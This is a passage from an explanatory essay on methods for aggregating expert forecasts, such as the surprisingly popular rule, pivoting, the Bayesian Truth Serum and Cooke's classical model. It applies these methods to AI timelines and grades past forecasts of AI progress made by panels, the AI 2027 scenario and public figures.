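Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence alone aren't enough to identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions with the same votes and confidence but opposite answers.

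| | Philadelphia model | Columbia model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of yes, from what everyone knows | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if yes is true | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if no is true | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| True and surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

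Someone who saw only the votes and the confidence couldn't tell the two questions apart. The predictions distinguish them because they depend on how many yes votes people would expect if the truth were different.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of honest people who share background knowledge, each hold an independent clue, and know how common each clue would be in either situation. Real respondents don't meet all these conditions, but some departures matter little. The rule still works if people predict the vote they would expect in the situation they think is more likely. If some people find the task too hard and guess an even split, that only moves the result closer to a majority vote.

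A more serious problem for the scaling dispute is that the rule works only if people's votes depend on the truth. If Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, more people would have learned so at school, and the votes would be different. But if nobody has yet run the experiments that would reveal whether scaling is enough, AI researchers might vote the same way in either case, and the rule couldn't show which answer is true. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence, and they suggest that a survey on an uncertain future should ask what is more likely "given current evidence."

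### How well it did on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in four subjects. Students judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, and online workers answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists decided whether skin lesions in photographs were benign or malignant. Art professionals and students sorted 90 modern artworks into price ranges.

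Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. The rule had little information to use on trivia, because respondents' average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions. Where respondents also rated their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

These gains are probably larger than a forecaster would see on ordinary questions. In most states the largest city isn't the capital, so people shown a list of largest cities can easily mistake them for capitals. For the trivia test, the researchers used a pilot survey to choose questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. In their simulations, with ideal respondents and randomly generated problems, a majority vote was already right 86% of the time. With 50 such problems and 30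 respondents, the rule beat the majority by a statistically significant margin in only about 40% of simulated studies, though the majority never significantly beat the rule.

The art test is the most relevant to AI. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned toward a low price. This was sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same fact again for every voter. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% of the votes supported it. AI researchers' shared caution after past AI winters could bias a vote on AGI in the same way, as could optimists' shared reliance on scaling curves.

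### Games and elections

Timeline forecasts are about the future, and the rule has done much worse on future events. Lee and colleagues applied it to all 256 games of the 2017 National Football League season. Each week they recruited 100 people online and used only the answers of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about football, 18 people on average. The rule picked 174 winners, against 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people (a tie counts as half) and 164.5 for a statistical model from the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight. In a game between Seattle and Philadelphia, only 42% picked Seattle, but that was more than the group expected, so the rule picked Seattle, which won.

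A lead of one and a half games in a season is negligible, and the researchers chose to focus on self-described experts after seeing the data. The rule did much worse when they included everyone. Participants also predicted one another poorly. Even among the experts, the correlation between predicted and actual agreement was only about 0.3.

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three further studies and announced their methods in advance. Students predicted football games, online workers predicted races in the 2018 US elections, and basketball fans, along with some sport psychology students, predicted basketball games. The researchers also quizzed the participants to find out who knew the subject.

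| Forecasts | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule | FiveThirtyEight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, best quiz scorers | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races, all respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| The same races, best quiz scorers | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
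| 465 basketball games, mostly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule did worse than a simple majority among ordinary students and slightly better among people who had shown they knew the subject. In the second group, it got 2.5 more football games, 3.5 more election races and 6.5 more basketball games right, differences that chance could easily produce. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

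Two results in the table matter more than the rule's narrow wins. Compared with the majority, the rule did worst among people who merely said they were experts on politics, so a forecaster using it on AI should test respondents' knowledge and not rely on job titles or confidence. FiveThirtyEight's models, which used past results and polls, also beat the rule in all three studies. Data of that kind are more useful than meta-predictions, but they mostly don't exist for AGI, which is the reason to consider the rule at all.

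### What language researchers expected each other to think of scaling

One survey can be used to apply the rule to scaling itself. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to handle human language, in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. It reports the answers of 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements and, for each one, estimated the share of their colleagues who would agree by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

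One statement was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, given the compute and data that could exist this century, will be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, but on average respondents predicted that 47% would. This was the largest gap in the survey.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
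| Scaling will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | Disagree |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | 58% | Agree |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 31% to 38% | Agree |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% | Agree, barely |

The surprisingly popular answer to the scaling statement is "disagree," which 83% of the respondents had chosen. The rule supported a majority whose members didn't realize how large it was, rather than a hidden minority. It also selected the skeptics' answer on two other questions: whether the field was too focused on scaling, and linguistic structure, on which respondents were evenly split.

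This is weak evidence for architectural skepticism, partly because the statement is so strong. It covers every important problem in the field and allows only "established existing techniques," so, as with the AAAI question, some scaling optimists could have disagreed with it. It also covers the whole century, so it may take decades to check the majority's answer.

Also, no researcher in 2022 knew whether scaling would be enough, whereas some of the minority on the Philadelphia question knew the real capital. The people with the most relevant private knowledge were probably those training the next generation of models at a few companies, and they could have made up only a small part of a sample in which 73% worked in academia. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months after the survey closed.

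Public discussion may also have inflated the predictions. Google had announced PaLM, a very large language model, in April, and scaling was a constant topic on Twitter, where 37% of the respondents had heard about the survey. People who see a few enthusiasts posting every day will overestimate how many there are. The enthusiasts' view will then look surprisingly unpopular in a survey, whether or not it is true.

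Some of the gap may come from people who had no idea what their colleagues thought and chose a range near the middle, a tendency Michael and colleagues mention. Respondents gave the same average prediction, 47%, for a statement that the main ethical problems of AI systems come down to data quality and accuracy, but only 25% agreed with it. The respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, at 20.9 percentage points.

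At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model solved about 50% of a standard set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters recruited a year earlier by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had expected the best result by then to be about 13%. Language models continued to improve faster than most forecasters expected, without the explicit grammar that half of the survey's respondents had thought necessary for some problems. This doesn't refute the 83%, because fast progress is compatible with a later limit. But a forecaster who took the surprisingly popular answer as a sign that progress would soon slow would have been badly wrong.

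We can roughly estimate how little the survey should count. Suppose a gap this large would appear 60% of the time if the skeptics were right and 50% of the time if they were wrong. These figures are guesses, set close together because public talk alone could easily produce the gap. The survey then multiplies the odds that the skeptics are right by 1.2, which raises their chances from 36% to 40%.

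### From votes to probabilities

The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer, while a timeline forecast needs a probability. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed a method called pivoting that works with numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average estimate of everyone else. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the distance between them:

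pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

Suppose a group wants to know how often a bent coin lands heads. Everyone has watched the same 10 flips, of which 3 were heads. Each person has also privately watched 10 other flips. The coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the private flips show 70% heads on average. People give the shared and private flips equal weight, so their estimates average 50%. That is too low because every estimate includes the same 10 unlucky flips.

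Each person then predicts the others' average. They know the others saw the same 30%, and they assume the others' private flips matched their own best estimate, which is 50% on average. The predictions therefore average 40%, halfway between 30% and 50%. The minimal pivot is 50 + (50 − 40), or 60%, which removes half the error.

The full correction would be the 10-point gap divided by the share of each person's evidence that is private. That share is one half here, so the correction would be 20 points and the answer exactly 70%. In practice, a forecaster rarely knows the share, but it can't be more than 1, so the gap itself is the smallest correction that fits the model. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for a larger correction.

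The method suits AI forecasts in one respect, because AI experts share much of their evidence. Suppose a panel gives an average probability of 60% to the claim that scaling will not produce the forecast capabilities, and predicts that the average will be 52%. The pivoted estimate is 68%. If the panel had predicted 66%, the pivoted estimate would be 54%. A forecaster can therefore reach different conclusions from two panels that hold the same opinions but predict different averages.

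Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two with real-world forecasts, in which the minimal pivot could significantly outperform the plain average. In coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that it helped most when the true frequency was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. Near the extremes, the formula can give impossible results. An average of 95% with a prediction of 85% would produce 105%, which the forecaster would have to cap.

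Pivoting also needs estimates of the same quantity that people are predicting. Putting the metasurvey's votes into the formula would give 17 + (17 − 47) = −13% as the chance that scaling is enough. This impossible result comes from treating the share of people who agree with a claim as their average probability for it.

In their 2022 paper *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, Tom Wilkening, Marcellin Martinie and Piers Howe replaced votes in the surprisingly popular rule with probabilities. Their version selects an answer if people's average probability for it is higher than the average they predicted. If experts give a claim 40% on average but expected an average of 30%, the rule selects the claim, even if most of them think it is false. The change gives well-informed people more influence, because an expert who is 95% sure counts for more than one who is 55% sure. On 500 test problems, the new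 version was more accurate than the original.

The same researchers had earlier proposed weighting each person by the gap between their own probability and their prediction of the average. An expert who says 70% and expects an average of 40% gets a weight of 30, and one who says 45% and expects 40% gets a weight of 5. Their weighted average is (30 × 70 + 5 × 45)/35, or about 66%, compared with a plain average of 57.5%. The idea is that people who knowingly depart from the crowd usually have a reason. But in a dispute as public as the one over scaling, this method would also give the most weight to habitual contrarians, who were the least accurate economists in Clements's data.

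*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, by Juntao Wang, Yang Liu and Yiling Chen, describes a method that needs no meta-predictions. The method compares each person's forecasts on many questions with other people's forecasts on the same questions. Informed people should tend to agree with each other in a way that guessers do not, so the method can score everyone before any question has resolved and give high scorers more weight. On 14 sets of human forecasts, it was more accurate than a range of existing methods.

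This could help a forecaster identify careless members of an AI panel, but it is a risky way to judge dissenters. If most of a field makes the same mistake, those who share it agree with one another and can score well, while someone who avoids it looks uninformed. The surprisingly popular rule is meant to pick out that person's answer. The two methods may therefore disagree about the same panel, and the forecaster would need to see outcomes to tell which is right.

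### The Bayesian Truth Serum

All the methods that use meta-predictions assume that people answer honestly, but some AI experts have reasons not to. An optimist who wanted optimism to look surprisingly popular could vote for it and claim to expect hardly any other optimists. Michael and colleagues gave $10 to charity for each respondent, no matter how carefully that person predicted the others' answers.

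Prelec had published a scoring system for this problem in 2004, which he called the Bayesian Truth Serum. A respondent who chooses answer k receives

score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the fraction of people who chose answer j, y_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that fraction, and p_j is the respondent's own prediction. Σ_j means the sum over all possible answers. The positive constant α sets how much predictions count. Higher scores are better.

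The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so it penalizes the optimist's trick. It works like the log score with the sign reversed.

Suppose that everyone predicts a split of 10% optimists and 90% skeptics, and the actual split is 20% to 80%. For the first part, each optimist gets ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, and each skeptic gets ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. Everyone gets the same score for their prediction, 0.2 × ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.8 × ln(0.90/0.80), or about −0.04. With α set to 1, each optimist scores 0.65 in total and each skeptic −0.16, and the whole group's scores sum to zero.

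Prelec argues that respondents who want to give the answer that will be surprisingly common should answer honestly, because their honest answer is their best guess. People reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think, so a skeptic tends to expect more skeptics than an optimist does. Each person should therefore believe that the rest of the group underestimates how common his or her opinion is.

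The result holds only if the group is large and the other respondents are honest too. It also requires people to trust a formula that few of them will check, though there is some evidence that they do trust it. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, such as leaving out inconvenient results. Those told that a charity donation would depend on their truth-serum scores admitted to more of these practices.

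The truth serum can discourage AI experts from shading their answers to suit an employer or an investor, but honest answers can still be wrong. People who sincerely believe a false theory would score highly if there were more of them than the others expected. A forecaster therefore can't use the scores to tell which camp is right unless the assumptions behind the surprisingly popular rule also hold.

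### Warnings from two AI panels

Meta-predictions are easy to misread. When given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, the average expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid," but the report mistakenly presented this figure as the chance of rapid progress.

An expected share of panelists is not a probability, because two experts can expect the same share and disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to call it rapid if it happens and 5% to do so if it doesn't. The second expert's expected share is 0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 5, which is also 23%.

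The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute penalized the squared error, so the second expert should report the average, 23%. If the penalty were the distance between the answer and the outcome, the expert should report the median, 5%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question.

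Critics also objected that the descriptions left no option for anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A member of the institute replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

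Asking experts separately for their own probability and for their prediction of the judges' later verdict would prevent this kind of misreading. A large difference between the two answers would show that the expert distrusts the judges. A forecaster who wants to use pivoting should add a third question, asking each expert to predict the average probability the other experts will give in the same survey.

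The other warning comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted the others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

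The lower estimates may be more reliable, because skill at understanding how other people think may go together with good judgment in general. In a 2021 experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that people rewarded for predicting another group's forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the events themselves.

But the tournament's result has a simpler explanation. Most people assume that others think roughly as they do, which makes anyone with typical opinions good at predicting the group. If the typical estimate is 3% and everyone expects the others to agree with them, someone who believes 2% will be off by one point and someone who believes 30% will be off by 27. Their errors in predicting the group would be the same even if the real risk were 30%.

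Using skill at predicting others' answers as a measure of expertise could therefore favor the most common view in the panel, so a forecaster would again be weighing views by how many people hold them. The institute described this skill only as a possible early indicator of reliability that it was still testing. The tournament also included many short-term questions about AI, and its participants underestimated progress on several of them.

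## Weight forecasters by their record on AI

Skill at predicting colleagues is at best an indirect sign of good judgment, and a record of accurate forecasts is a more direct one. Nobody has a record on AGI, but several hundred people now have one on smaller questions about AI, such as how well a model would score on a test by a certain date. Two formulas can turn such records into weights. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to people who are calibrated and precise, while David Budescu and Eva Chen's contribution weights are higher for people who improve the group's forecast.

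### Cooke's classical model

Cooke, a mathematician, published his model in 1991 for problems with little data, such as volcanic hazards and the reliability of new machinery. Its uses include more than 20 years of advice on the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). The steps below follow *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026).

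1. Experts answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each one they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who puts the 95th percentile at 80 sees a 5% chance of anything higher.

2. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. For a calibrated expert, the true answers fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run.

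3. The analyst counts the true answers in each bin and computes T = 2 × Σ n_k ln(n_k / e_k), where n_k is the count in bin k and e_k is the count that the percentages imply. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).

4. The information score rewards narrow ranges. It equals Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k), averaged over the questions, where p_k is the bin's probability and r_k is the share of the whole range of plausible answers that the bin covers.

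5. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff gets no weight, and the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

Suppose two people forecast AI's scores on 20 benchmarks, each running from 0 to 100. Ann's percentiles are scores of 20, 50 and 80 on every benchmark. Ben expects slower progress, so his are 20, 40 and 70.

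| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration | Information | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count implied by the percentiles | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| Ann | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 97% |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0.017 | 0.39 | 3% |

Ben's T is 2 × (5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln 5), or 10.2, because the other two bins match and add nothing. A calibrated forecaster would do this badly less than 2% of the time. Ben's narrower ranges give him a higher information score, but this hardly matters because Ann's calibration score is about 50 times his. Information scores vary slowly, and *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, on a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, calls even a twofold difference very noticeable.

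### When the questions share a cause

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but questions about AI benchmarks aren't, because one unexpectedly good generation of models can raise the scores on all the benchmarks at once. A calibrated forecaster who failed to foresee that generation would seem to have made many separate mistakes.

In Calleo's simulations with related questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. The simplest correction multiplies T by the effective number of questions and divides it by the actual number. The effective number of questions works much like the effective number of experts. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones.

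If Ben's 20 benchmarks counted as 10 independent questions, his T would halve to 5.1 and his calibration score would rise to 0.16. His weight would rise from 3% to 23% with the same answers. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not solve this problem, because by Calleo's formula, if the underlying correlation between any two questions is at least 0.25, any number of them counts as at most about 15 independent ones. An analyst using Cooke's model on AI forecasters should therefore mix benchmark scores with questions about company revenue, robots, chip supply and workplace use.

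### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed weighting forecasters by how much each one improves the group's average forecast. The analyst scores that average with and without each person. A person's contribution is how much the group's error rises without them, averaged over many events. People with negative contributions get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

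In this example, three people forecast two events, and only the first happened. A forecast's error is its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The whole group's average error is 0.139.

| | Event that happened | Event that did not | Own average error | Group's error without this person | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 90% | 60% | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.002 |
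| Eli | 90% | 60% | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.002 |
| Fay | 30% | 10% | 0.250 | 0.185 | 0.046 |

Fay is the least accurate of the three but contributes by far the most. Dana and Eli duplicate each other, so removing one of them barely affects the group's accuracy, whereas Fay adds doubt about the second event that the other two lacked. A formula based on individual accuracy would have given Fay the lowest weight. Contribution weights therefore suit a panel with a dissenting minority better, as long as the dissent is sometimes useful.

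They can also be very misleading on a small sample. Weighting people in proportion to these contributions would give Fay 91% of the weight and raise the group's error on the same two events from 0.139 to 0.218. A person's contribution to an equally weighted average shows that they deserve some weight, but two events are too few to determine how much.

### How well the formulas have worked

Most experts need a check like this. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate.

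Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies when the analysts tested them on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights, which is a lenient test. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to an earlier set of 45 comparisons. It adds that those comparisons measured success by the product of calibration and information, which is also the basis for Cooke's weights.

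A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, and Cooke's weights still outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came entirely from precision: the combined forecasts were about twice as informative as with equal weights, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable range, but it is less attractive for AGI timelines, where a falsely narrow range could do the most harm.

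Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on 1,233 people who had forecast almost 200 current events. Forecasts averaged with these weights were more accurate than both a plain average and an average weighted by each person's own accuracy. The same was true of economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

Weighting matters most when some of the forecasters are poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's model to a panel of language models. Majority votes and equal averages were competitive when every model was strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models.

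### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of scored forecasts that covers both experts and superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by the time of the September 2025 report. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the log scores are calculated from them.

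| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' log score | Superforecasters' log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 2.45 | 3.77 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.55 | 2.60 |

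The results surprised both groups, and the superforecasters much more. But all four results share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to four.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

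So the experts on each subject expected more of its technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. The AI experts may have known something about language models that the superforecasters didn't, or they may have shared the optimism common among people who work on a technology, at a time when it happened to be right. Four questions are too few to tell which.

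The two groups don't rank the same way in every contest either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that in Jacob Steinhardt's contests on AI benchmarks, which began in 2021, experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. Before refining weights, a forecaster should check that the weighted panel would have beaten the trend formula.

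### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

LEAP's panelists have also forecast slower progress than occurred. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within a few weeks of the survey closing. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved just five. According to a note in the article, four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total.

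The panel's forecasts of time horizon held up a little longer. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours at 80% success, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

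Todd, who is on the panel, found the same pattern outside benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But they correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

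Superforecasters don't always give the latest dates for AI milestones. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, in 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) attributes the early date to the test's design and use rather than to optimism about AI. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where machines have an advantage, and testers try so many systems that one could pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in this explanation, but an early date can reflect a low opinion of the test.

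The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

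The researchers' median was 2054, but they may still have given 2026 some probability, and scoring them would require knowing how much each gave to so early a date. Todd recorded a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which gives a log score of 2.66. LEAP's experts were closer than the conference researchers, but their question was easier. Murphy and colleagues reported that the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

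### The grading of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough specific predictions for its authors to compare the pace of real progress with the scenario's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means progress was half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65. By that summer, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9. At a pace of 0.75, a development the scenario expected in 12 months would take 16.

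The scenario overestimated some measures of progress and underestimated others. It predicted that AI would fix 85% of the real software problems in the test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached that October. But revenue exceeded its predictions. OpenAI's was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, when the scenario predicted $38 billion for the leading company.

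The scenario's qualitative predictions held up well for 2025 and less well for mid-2026. It predicted that China would have merged its AI projects into a national effort by then, but China has not. The leading American companies have not reached the level of security it described. Responses also barely changed in one survey that its authors had chosen to track public concern about AI, and they call this their biggest error.

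The authors assigned these scores themselves, and the results depend on how the scores are averaged. In February, averaging by category of prediction gave 0.58 to 0.66, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Even at 0.58, the scenario was closer than most of the panels, and unlike them it mostly predicted events too early.

Its authors also did well in a survey that wasn't designed around their own story. Of the 413 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st and his colleague Thomas Larsen 16th, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Both were least accurate in forecasting results on a test of AI research tasks, where they expected more progress than happened.

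### Named skeptics and company leaders

Famous people are harder to grade than panels because they rarely give probabilities and their critics remember only the failures. A fair grader counts only claims with a deadline and claims that something will never happen, since a single counterexample can refute the latter.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | No taxi service without drivers, with free choice of pickup and destination even within a limited area, before 2032 | Wrong; Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
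| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Wrong by years |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text alone will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025; made-up facts and reasoning errors will persist | Right |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | AI agents will stay unreliable in 2025, except perhaps in narrow uses | Mostly right, with a large exception for programming |
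| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | In three to five years nobody sensible will build AI around today's kind of language model | Open until 2028 to 2030 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Mostly wrong outside programming |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong on the date |
| Gary Marcus, after July 2025 | Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong by September 2026 |

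Brooks deserves more credit than his row suggests. In 2018, when many car companies were promising self-driving cars by about 2020, he expected self-driving services to spread slowly from a few restricted areas, which they did. He also publicly grades his own predictions every January. LeCun was also right when he said in October 2026 that no car could yet drive itself everywhere in all conditions.

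Marcus and Altman made nearly opposite predictions about agents in 2025, and the evidence supports Marcus for most work. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that agents offered as personal assistants struggled to win users that year. But by September, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Marcus had allowed for narrow exceptions, but Claude Code was earning too much to fit that description easily.

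The skeptics have been most accurate about reliability and the physical world, and least accurate when they named something that language models could not do. Within a few years, models could solve ARC puzzles, reason about everyday objects and do original mathematics. Many of the skeptics' best predictions were also safe, because existing problems usually last another year. A 95% forecast that nearly everybody shared would earn little credit under the log score.

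Company leaders have made the opposite mistake, predicting advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found that only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Nobody's accuracy can be measured from five predictions chosen for their prominence, and a verdict of "missed" doesn't distinguish a claim that came true a few months late from one that was decades off. Todd's summary is more useful. He found that what AI company leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. That makes them more accurate than the researchers who expected a major mathematical proof in 2054. However, Todd's finding covered the previous 18 months of AI, and Musk's robotaxis were much further behind schedule.

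None of these people has made enough clear predictions for either formula to assign them a weight. Cooke's model requires percentiles on a common set of questions, and contribution weights require a group that has answered the same questions. A forecaster can only use such records roughly, for instance by pushing back an executive's date for a software milestone by up to a year.

### A good benchmark record may not extend to AGI

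This scoring matters less because the forecasters with the best records in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero.

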